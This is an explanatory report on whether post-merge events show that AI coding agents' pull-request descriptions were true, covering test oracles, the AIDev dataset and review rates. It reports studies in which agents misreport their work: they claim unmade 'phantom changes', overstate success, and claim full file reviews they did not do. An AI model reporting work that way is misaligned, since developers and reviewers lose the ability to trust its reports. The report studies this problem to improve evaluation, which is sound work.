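# Do outcomes after merge show whether AI-generated code did what it claimed?

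## What does a code change claim, and what would show that the claim is true?

AI coding agents, such as OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, edit files, run commands and submit code changes with some autonomy. Each change comes with a written description of what it does, and often the agent writes that too. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows Claude Code writing the description automatically when it submits its work. A project that accepts the change also accepts the description, which can be wrong.

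After a code change is merged, tests pass or fail, people repair or remove the new code, and users report faults. Researchers have begun to treat these events as evidence about whether the change's description was true. The strength of that evidence depends on what the description claimed and how reliably each event indicates whether the claim is true.

### One change, from issue to aftermath

In an invented example, a small team maintains an open-source booking calendar on GitHub, a site where projects host their code. A user opens an issue, a public report of a problem, saying that when she exports her calendar, every event after the spring clock change appears an hour late. A maintainer assigns the issue to a coding agent. The agent edits two files and opens a pull request (PR), which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch, or parallel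 line of work, into another. The PR's description reads, "Fixes exported events shifting by an hour when clocks change. Other exports are unaffected. All tests pass."

The new pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests the code. All 400 of the project's tests pass. A maintainer then reviews the change by reading it and commenting on it. She asks for a clearer function name, and the agent supplies one in a further commit (a saved set of edits). She then merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the project's main code. Some projects automate the merge. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* describes a setting that merges a pull request once it meets every requirement.

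Five weeks later, a user in Chile might report that her events are still an hour off, and somebody might submit a follow-up fix. A maintainer might find that the change caused errors in the payroll system and revert it, which means merging a new change that removes the old one. Or nobody might edit those lines for a year. These are all post-merge outcomes.

The part of the story before the merge follows a real case reproduced in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). Copilot received an issue, wrote a patch with a detailed description, and answered a human reviewer's comments with another commit.

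### The kinds of claim

The invented description contains three claims, each of a different kind, and different evidence would settle each one. The table lists the common kinds of claim, with examples from the same imaginary calendar.

| Kind of claim | Example | What has to hold for it to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes a stated bug | "Exported events no longer shift by an hour" | The reported fault is gone in every case the issue covers |
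| Adds a feature | "Users can export to a spreadsheet" | The new behaviour exists and matches the request |
| Leaves behaviour unchanged | "Reorganises the export code" | Every input gives the same result as before |
| Runs faster | "Halves export time" | Measured time falls by half under stated conditions |
| Closes a vulnerability | "Blocks access to other people's calendars" | No input, however hostile, still gets through |
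| Passes all tests | "All tests pass" | A test run on this exact code ended without a failure |

The claim "all tests pass" is the easiest to check, because it concerns a single past event recorded in the CI log, though a pass doesn't show that the tests were useful. Claims that behaviour is unchanged or that a vulnerability is closed are the hardest. They cover every possible input, so one counterexample refutes them, but going any length of time without finding one doesn't prove them. Claims of speed can't be checked without a number. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* tells contributors who claim better performance or lower memory use to include figures that support the claim and to describe the less obvious downsides.

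Watanabe and colleagues sorted 213 merged Claude Code pull requests by hand, along with 221 that people wrote without an agent. Of the agent's pull requests, 31.0% fixed bugs and 26.8% added features. Another 24.9% were meant to restructure code without changing its behaviour, compared with 14.9% of the human ones, and 5.2% were meant to improve performance. The scheme has no security category, so a security fix would presumably count as a bug fix. The sorting took some judgement, and the two raters agreed on 75.8% of the labels before a third person helped settle the rest.

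With the other categories included, these shares add up to more than 100% because one pull request often has several purposes. Watanabe and colleagues found more than one purpose in 39.9% of the agent's pull requests and 12.2% of the human ones. This makes it harder to check individual claims against later events, since most such events apply to the whole pull request. If a maintainer reverts the calendar change, the revert removes all of it and doesn't show which of the three sentences was false, so "All tests pass" may still have been true.

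### Did it work, did it break anything, is it good?

A later event can bear on three separate questions: whether the change did what its description claimed, whether it broke something else, and whether the code is any good. A change can do well on one and badly on another. The calendar example can go wrong in at least four ways:

- The export now gives the right times, but the payroll system had been subtracting an hour to compensate, and staff lose an hour's pay. The claimed fix is real and the change still caused damage.
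- The agent edited a conversion function that the export never calls. Events are still an hour late, all 400 tests pass, and nothing else is different. The claim is false and nothing broke.
- The agent pasted the same sixty-line routine into six files. The times are right, and a maintainer rewrites all six files a month later because she can't stand them. The claim is true and the code is poor.
- The code is short, clear and in the project's style, and it moves the clock the wrong way for countries south of the equator. A reviewer would call it good code, and the claim is false for a good part of the world.

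The function that the export never calls is the hardest case for post-merge evidence. Nobody is worse off, so nobody has a new reason to complain, and the project's history may look the same as it would after a successful fix. The pasted routine presents the opposite problem, because its claim is true but the later rewrite makes the change look like a failure.

Agent code is revised for several reasons even before it is merged. Watanabe and colleagues examined revisions to Claude Code's pull requests and found that 47.7% involved bug fixes, 29.0% documentation, 27.1% restructuring and 23.4% style, with some revisions in more than one category. Counting every revision as a sign of broken code would therefore be wrong about half the time.

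A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails because of it. Testing research has focused heavily on catching regressions, and Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, think it has done so too heavily. Drawing on their work at Meta, they distinguish tests that catch regressions from tests that catch faults in new functionality. They argue that most automatic test generators are caught in a "Regression Only Trap". These tools keep only tests that pass on the current version of the code, so the tests cannot catch a bug already in that version, whether new or years old. Tests generated this way after the agent's edit could catch later changes that break the calendar, but they would not help show whether the edit itself worked.

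### The test oracle problem

Nobody can judge whether an exported event has the right time without knowing what that time is. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains it with a function that should return true for leap years. If the function returns false for 1900, it is correct, but only a person or program that already knows the rule about centuries can tell. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. This case is easy because the rule is public. For most real programs, nobody has written down the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious.

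Mughal and Bilal then distinguish seven sources of authority for a verdict. Six of them could apply to a single line in the calendar's tests that expects a certain event to export as 15:00. The test's author may have taken 15:00 from the issue, which serves as a specification, from an independent calendar program, or from the previous version of the code. A person may have supplied it, or a language model may have produced it from what it learned in training, with no outside reference. The author may also have run the new code and copied its output. A test written that way passes by construction, so it catches later changes in behaviour but misses any fault already there. The line of test code looks the same in all six cases. The seventh source needs no expected value, since a crash is wrong whatever the right answer was. Of the 83 studies of AI-supplied oracles in their review, just over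 half reached a verdict without any specification.

Which source is suitable depends on the kind of claim. Harman and colleagues describe the "regression oracle", the rule that a change should preserve what the previous version did. This is the right standard for a claim of unchanged behaviour. It doesn't work for the behaviour a bug fix is meant to correct, because the claim is that the old behaviour was a mistake. A new feature has no old behaviour to compare with. The oracle that projects can get most easily is therefore close to useless for bug fixes and new features, the two kinds of claim that agents make most often.

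Even a well-informed person may not have a single right answer. Harman and colleagues report from Meta's testing of social platforms that the correct behaviour for one user can contradict what is correct for another. The calendar's users may well disagree about whether a weekly 9:00 call with colleagues abroad should stay at 9:00 when only one country changes its clocks.

Barr and colleagues use "ground truth" to mean an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and they add that people can know it only in the most trivial cases. In this report, the ground truth is whether the claim in a code change's description is true. Anything measurable that researchers use in its place, such as a revert, is a proxy.

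### How to score a proxy

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They note that an oracle cannot in general be both. Real outcomes are neither, so it is more useful to measure how close they come. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that an outcome flags, and would be 100% for a sound oracle. Specificity is the share of true claims that an outcome leaves unflagged, and would be 100% for a complete oracle.

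An invented example shows how the measures behave. Suppose a project merges 1,000 changes, and we somehow know which 100 of them make false claims. Maintainers later revert 20 of those 100, and 9 of the 900 changes whose claims were true.

| | Revert | No revert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim false | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Claim true | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 29 | 971 | 1,000 |

A revert is strong evidence that a change's claim is false, but the absence of a revert is hardly any evidence that the claim is true. Of the 100 changes with false claims, 20 are reverted, a sensitivity of 20%. Of the 900 with true claims, 891 are not reverted, a specificity of 99%. Before the outcome is known, a given claim has a 10% chance of being false. A revert raises that chance to 69% (20 of 29), while the absence of one lowers it only to 8.2% (80 of 971).

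The 69% depends on how common false claims are. If the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only 10 claims in 1,000 were false, maintainers would revert about 2 changes with false claims and about 10 with true ones, so the chance that a reverted change's claim was false would be 17%. A figure from one set of projects may therefore not apply to another, even if maintainers behave the same way in both.

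Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Here, one rater is the rule "revert means false, no revert means true" and the other is the ground truth. They agree on 911 changes, or 91.1%, but two raters who assigned "false" at random at the same rates would agree 87.7% of the time, because most claims are true and most changes are not reverted. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (0.911 − 0.877) / (1 − 0.877), or about 0.28. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows the same gap in real data. It compared an automatic rule for classifying code edits with a human's labels and found 93.7% agreement but a kappa of 0.60, since most of the edits belonged to one class.

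An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. In the invented project, the odds of a revert are 20 to 80 for false claims and 9 to 891 for true ones, which gives a ratio of about 25. That is a very large association, even though reverts miss four in five false claims. Published studies mostly use odds ratios to compare code authors. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which agent pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days. Such a ratio doesn't measure how often the outcome correctly indicates whether a claim is true.

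The hardest number to get in practice is the 80 false claims that reverts missed. Someone who investigates all 29 reverts can work out that 69% of them involved false claims. To learn that reverts catch only a fifth of all false claims, they would also have to check a sample of the 971 changes that nobody reverted, even though nothing seems wrong with them.

### The AIDev dataset

Many studies in this field use one dataset, AIDev. Li and colleagues gathered 932,791 pull requests by the five agents named at the start, up to 1 August 2025. The pull requests come from 116,211 GitHub repositories (a repository holds one project's code and history). A curated subset of 33,596 comes from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. This subset also includes review comments, the edits in each commit, linked issues and a timeline of events for each pull request.

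*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 pull requests from Codex in the subset and 459 from Claude Code, so a pooled result is largely a result about Codex as it was in mid-2025. A GPT model assigned each pull request one purpose, and *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 14,450 features and 8,106 fixes. These single labels don't identify the mixed pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues often found. The repositories are also not a random sample of GitHub, since, as *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) points out, a repository is included because somebody used an agent there.

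The agent labels come from metadata, which doesn't prove who wrote the code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the searches behind the first release, which include branch names beginning with "codex/", Devin's bot account and the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged agent pull requests and judged that the agent had made substantive code changes in 88.9% and that a human had written 6.2%. The rest were unclear. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports that at least 5% of the human pull requests used for comparison also disclose help from an agent. Any such check would miss developers who use an agent locally and delete the trace.

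No AIDev table has a column for whether a description was true. Li and colleagues' open questions include how consistent the descriptions are with the code, and which pull requests reach production and stay there without a revert or an urgent fix.

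## How often does an AI-written description misstate the change?

Published rates range from under 2% to over a third, and much of the variation comes from differences in what the studies compared the agent's words with. Some compared a description with the diff, the line-by-line record of what a change adds and deletes, while others compared an agent's report with a log of the agent's actions. None ran merged code to check whether a pull request's description was true.

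### Descriptions that don't match the diff

The largest count comes from *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026). It covers 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev's curated subset, limited to those with permissive licences and the six most common task types. The paper defines message-code inconsistency as the degree to which a pull request's title and body diverge from its code changes. One of its examples is a description that claims changes to tests when the diff touches no test file.

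They scored every pull request from 0 to 1 with a formula:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part checks whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the pull request edited the kinds of file the description mentions, and the task-type part checks whether the wording suits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". A score below 0.61 counted as high inconsistency, and 406 descriptions (1.7%) scored below that.

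The true figure is probably higher. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, with a kappa of 0.89 for their agreement. In that sample, 74% of the descriptions the formula flagged were misaligned, but it flagged only 55% of the misaligned ones. This implies about 42 misaligned descriptions, of which the formula missed 19. If it missed them at the same rate everywhere, about 4.6% of all the descriptions would be misaligned. That estimate is rough, because the sample seems to contain more low-scoring pull requests than a random sample would. Both figures also count partially aligned descriptions as aligned.

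Gong and colleagues hand-labelled another 374 flagged pull requests, bringing the total to 974. They sorted the 432 partial or full mismatches into eight types. In 45.4% of the mismatches, the description listed "phantom changes", which the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or generic text. Five rarer types made up the rest. Only phantom changes are plainly false claims, because every sentence in a description that omits changes can still be true, and a placeholder may contain no claim.

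Agents differed widely, and so did the fate of their flagged pull requests:

| Agent | Flagged | Share of its pull requests | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
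| All | 406 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Much of the gap of 52 percentage points in the last row comes from Copilot. Excluding Copilot, maintainers accepted about 62% of flagged pull requests and 83% of the others. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Their advice suggests that many of the flagged pull requests were unfinished attempts, which a maintainer would reject however the agent had described them.

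Flagged pull requests that were merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the rest. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged merges and averages only about 34 hours, so three very slow merges seem to account for much of the 55.8-hour average. The link between inconsistency and both outcomes still held in regressions that controlled for agent, task type and the size of the change.

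Those 115 are only 0.6% of all merges in the data. Reviewers have therefore already removed most of the descriptions that visibly don't fit the code before anyone studies post-merge outcomes.

### Why similarity scores look so good

Two other studies of AIDev found little wrong with agents' descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with diffs in 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 merged human ones. It used CodeBERT, a model that turns text or code into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. The median similarity between description and diff was 0.938 for agents and 0.935 for humans, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. A second model, GraphCodeBERT, gave 0.83 and 0.81. Word overlap was close to zero for both groups.

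A score of 0.94 is weaker evidence of an accurate description than it seems, because CodeBERT gave no agent pull request a score below 0.72, and the study has no comparison scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diffs. A bigger problem is that Ogenrwot and Businge removed the plus and minus signs that mark added and deleted lines, so their method doesn't distinguish additions from deletions. The description "Adds a check for expired passwords" would get the same score whether the change added that check or deleted it.

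Gong and colleagues tested whether a different embedding model could find inconsistent descriptions. The model flagged 60% of all pull requests, but in the hand-labelled sample only 8% of those it flagged had inconsistent descriptions.

Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, report a median similarity of 0.86 for agents' pull request descriptions and 0.88 for humans'. That score compares the description with the pull request's commit messages, not with its code, so an agent that makes the same false statement in both places scores well. For individual commits, they had a model write a message from the diff and compared it with the real message. Agents scored 0.72 on this measure and humans scored 0.68. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that these measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

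High average similarity and a small share of badly mismatched descriptions can both be true, especially when one of the studies covers only merged pull requests. More importantly, a description can closely match the edited text and still be wrong about what the program does when it runs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to set up the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The setup routine was discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

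The report and the edit were both about creating tables, so an embedding model would have scored them as similar. Gong and colleagues' formula would probably have passed the report too. The user found the fault by running the program.

### Reports of success when the work was incomplete

Studies that check agents' reports against logs of their work find many more problems. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents in public repositories. A work report is a message in which an agent tells the developer what it has done. One researcher checked the claims against the conversation and the agent's recorded actions up to that point, and a second verified the labels. In total, 162 reports (37.24%) made at least one claim that contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported. The published scores for their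 automatic detector imply that about a fifth of 2,356 individual claims had one of these problems.

This rate isn't directly comparable with 1.7% because it covers chat reports, which nobody had yet reviewed, and includes unsupported claims that may have been true. Yang and colleagues say it describes their sample, not all coding sessions.

They also examined 339 claims that developers had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. The agents had often done real work and run real checks. In one case, two tests of database indexes passed and the agent said all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes for one kind of table that the task covered. In another, the agent reported that a fix was running in production and healthy. It had run a real health check, but on the previous version, and the new one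 had not started.

Those admitted cases come from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, in which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for points where a developer corrected or objected to an agent. They found 16,118 such points and classed 22.58% of them as inaccurate self-reporting. This is a share of visible complaints, so it isn't the probability that a report is false, and it excludes every false report that the developer believed. The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of complaints fell. The rise was not statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools, so it may partly reflect a shift from one to the other.

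*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their recorded actions. The records contradicted nine reports, in all of which the agent claimed to have completed the task. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, but the final version of that code had never run. An agent's admission of failure therefore seems much more trustworthy than its claim of success.

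Even an agent's simple claims about its own actions can be unreliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output, yet the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model judged what the agents told the user, and found that they explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file. The study tested reviews, not code changes, but a pull request might well include the claim "I checked every file".

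AI companies also track this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (safety reports) it publishes with new models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding. Anthropic describes its Opus 4.8 model as much less likely than earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. Digital Applied's marketing blog (2026) reports second-hand figures from a later Anthropic card, which put dishonest code summaries at 4.6% of cases for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of 100 runs in the file reviews, so how honest a model looks can depend on the task and on what counts as a false report.

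### Turning a description into a checkable claim

A later event can refute a description only if the description rules something out. Here are two possible descriptions of the invented calendar change:

- **Vague:** "Improves time-zone handling in calendar exports."
- **Precise:** "An event set for 15:00 in Madrid in April now exports as 15:00. Before this change it exported as 16:00."

| Later event | Vague description | Precise description |
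|---|---|---|
| A user in Madrid shows that her 15:00 April event still exports as 16:00 | Not refuted, since other cases may have improved | Refuted |
| A user in Chile reports that her events are an hour off | Not refuted, for the same reason | Not refuted, since it covers only Madrid |
| A maintainer reverts the change because it upset the payroll system | Not refuted | Not refuted, since the export may have been right |
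| Nobody reports anything for a year | Still can't be checked | Anyone can check it by exporting one event |

No event in the table could show that the vague description is false, and such descriptions are common. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) cites a study of five open-source projects in which about 44% of commit messages lacked sufficient detail.

A researcher who wants to use post-merge events therefore has to restate the description first. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. In their example, an agent tested a plugin's startup against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. When the test finished, the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next try. Their rewritten report states that startup with the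 mock client took 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real program remains to be checked, so the user knows what to try next.

Restating a claim also requires deciding how broadly it applies. The calendar agent originally wrote "Fixes exported events shifting by an hour when clocks change". The report from Chile refutes this claim if it covers every country, but the claim may be true if it covers only the user who opened the issue. A researcher who chooses between these readings after seeing the report is also choosing the result. To make the claim testable, the researcher should base the reading on the description and the linked issue before anyone looks at what happened after the merge.

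Some descriptions will contain no checkable claims, and these need their own label. Counting them as true because nothing refuted them would favour agents that say little. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about training, where rewarding only the absence of false claims would encourage omission. They suggest testing an evaluation with three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. The three should get the same score for the work but different scores for the reporting.

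## Does the merge itself show that a change works?

A merge shows that someone with authority over a project accepted a change. That person may have run the code, read it closely or only glanced at the description, and the merge looks much the same in the project's history each time. A merge alone is therefore weak evidence that the description is true. It also limits what later evidence can cover, because only merged changes can cause a production failure or need a follow-up fix, so that evidence leaves out any false claims that maintainers rejected.

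### How the merge decision shapes later evidence

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that 71.5% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset were merged. The rate ranged from 43.0% for GitHub Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI Codex. Across kinds of work, it ranged from 55% for performance changes to 84% for documentation, with bug fixes at 64%.

In an invented example, two projects each receive 1,000 changes from the same agent, and 200 of each project's changes make false claims. One project reviews strictly and the other leniently. Both later revert 20% of the merged changes with false claims and 1% of those with true ones, as in the earlier revert example.

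| | Strict project | Lenient project |
|---|---|---|
| False claims merged | 40 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| True claims merged | 600 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Share of merged changes with false claims | 6% | 17% |
| Merged changes later reverted | 14 of 640 (2.2%) | 40 of 920 (4.3%) |
| Chance that a reverted change's claim was false | 57% | 80% |

The agent did equally good work for both projects, yet its revert rate is twice as high in the lenient one. Comparing Codex with Copilot after the merge could mislead a researcher in the same way. Maintainers rejected far more of Copilot's work, so a low revert rate for Copilot might reflect that filtering and not the agent. The example also assumes that reverts catch the same share of false claims in both projects. But strict reviewers probably remove the obvious failures first, and the false claims they miss may be the ones that later events such as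 reverts also fail to reveal.

Whether an agent's change is merged seems to depend heavily on where the agent submits it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 agent changes meant to improve performance. The acceptance rate rose with the agent's track record in the repository, from between 31% and 37% to 70%, and with the share of other agent pull requests the repository had already merged, from 33% to 84%. They detected no such difference in the tests or measurements that came with a change, which a reader would want to see before believing that the change works.

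### What careful maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of agent-written patches (proposed code changes) for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark's automated grader scores each patch by running tests on it. METR examined how many of the patches that pass would also satisfy maintainers who reviewed them closely.

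Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Those three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open, and METR did not tell them who had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, giving their main reason for any request. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

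Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR needed a baseline. It had the maintainers also review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them which patches these were. They accepted only about 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the automated tests than with the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences may come from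 the reviewer as much as the project.

The 68% means that maintainers would have sent back nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had once merged. Most of their objections were probably about minor fixes, since they judged the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable on average. Even so, if a second review of the same code often leads to a different decision, a single merge decision is a noisy measurement.

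The maintainers rejected patches for three main kinds of reasons. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or ignored the project's standards. In the invented calendar change, the first kind would contradict "Fixes exported events shifting by an hour" and the second would contradict "Other exports are unaffected". The third would contradict neither claim, so a rejection rate of one half doesn't mean half of the claims were false.

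The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 4 Opus barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the share of patches that maintainers accepted, but many more of its failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. When METR loosened the standard to accept any patch that the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Still, some patches that passed the tests failed at the core task, so careful reviewers do catch false claims that tests miss.

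METR attaches several caveats to these results:

- Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, as a human contributor normally would. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems.
- The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.
- Reviewers had no CI results, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.
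- METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. Benchmark tests can be wrong, but in a check of 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, the grader had rejected valid work on only one issue.

### Why a rejection is a poor label for a false claim

Maintainers reject many pull requests, but a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the pull request's claim was false. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. Two annotators independently read the comments, CI results and commit history of each one, and agreed with a kappa of about 0.90.

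The study found an observable technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work, in only 35.7% of the closed pull requests. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, either because someone had already submitted the same change, a newer one had replaced it, or the pull request had become inactive. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for closing. Even if all of those were technical failures, the total would be only about 69%.

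A pull request may be rejected even though its claim is true. If a colleague had fixed the calendar's handling of the clock change the day before the agent did, the maintainer would close the agent's pull request as a duplicate, although its code worked.

Treating rejections as failures would also distort comparisons between agents. Peralta and colleagues found technical failures in 47.8% of Codex's rejected pull requests and 24.2% of Devin's. Counting every rejection as a technical failure would therefore overstate the observed failures about twofold for Codex and fourfold for Devin.

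Ehsani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after labelling 562 rejected pull requests by hand. The largest group, 228 (41%), closed without meaningful human interaction, and another 142 (25%) were duplicates. CI or test failures accounted for 99 (18%). Reviewers called the implementation incorrect or incomplete in 34 cases (6%).

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from pull requests that were closed without explanation. When those are excluded, technical problems account for 53% of the rejections in Peralta and colleagues' sample and 40% in Ehsani and colleagues'. A rejection is more useful when it comes with an explanation, particularly one written by a reviewer. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Hindi and colleagues in which functional failures were the main problem among rejected agent pull requests with review comments. Most rejected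 pull requests in that study had no inline comments.

Qi and colleagues ran both merged and rejected changes. Of the merged changes, 18 of 30 delivered the promised speed-up, compared with only 6 of 23 rejected ones. This suggests that maintainers' decisions carry some information about whether a claim is true, although they rejected some true claims and merged a good many changes that fell short. The comparison is rough because the rejected changes all came with a reported measurement and got only a three-run pilot, while the merged ones all changed a test.

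### How much review do agent changes get?

METR's reviewers were paid to read every patch, but ordinary pull requests often get much less attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded review from anyone, human or machine. About 84% had no recorded human participation, counting those that only automated reviewers had examined. The 61.4% figure is widely misquoted as the share without recorded human review, including in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026).

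Duma and colleagues also compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories:

| | Agent, all repositories | Agent, shared repositories | Human, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Automated review only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared repositories, about 30% of both agent and human pull requests had some recorded human participation. The share of agent pull requests with no recorded review there was less than half the headline figure. Light review is therefore not unique to agents, and the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of repositories. Li and colleagues had earlier found no explicit review for 75.3% of human pull requests and 58.2% of agent ones in AIDev's first release.

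These figures describe traces of review, so they can understate or overstate how much review took place. If a maintainer reads a change carefully and merges it without commenting, Duma and colleagues count that as no review. But they count comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. In the shared repositories, about a quarter of the human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. The data also include pull requests that nobody merged.

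*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracks only merged pull requests over time, using a different collection. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. AIDev's curated subset ends in August 2025, so its figures may describe an early period when people were unusually willing to merge agent code without review.

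The improvement depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the code. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agent code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. She knows what she asked for, which helps her test the agent's claim, but she may share its misunderstanding of the problem.

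Visible review may also do little to check whether the claim is true. Of the 364 merged agent pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% showed neither a round of feedback and revision nor any edits by a reviewer. For Codex, the figure was 165 out of 167. When reviewers did intervene, they dealt more often with missing tests, CI settings or project conventions than with the core behaviour.

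Review bots don't clearly make up for missing human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 45.2% of agent pull requests reviewed only by bots, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. This doesn't show that bots are stricter, because people also abandoned more of the bot-reviewed pull requests (34.9% compared with 21.6%). Many may have gone unmerged because nobody came back to them.

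The number of review comments isn't a reliable measure of how well anyone checked a claim, either. Across all repositories, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that merged agent changes that later needed a verified fix had slightly fewer review comments and shorter reviews than those that didn't. Within a single repository, the pattern for comments reversed, and changes with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, probably because difficult changes attract both more discussion and more bugs.

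### What static-analysis warnings can show

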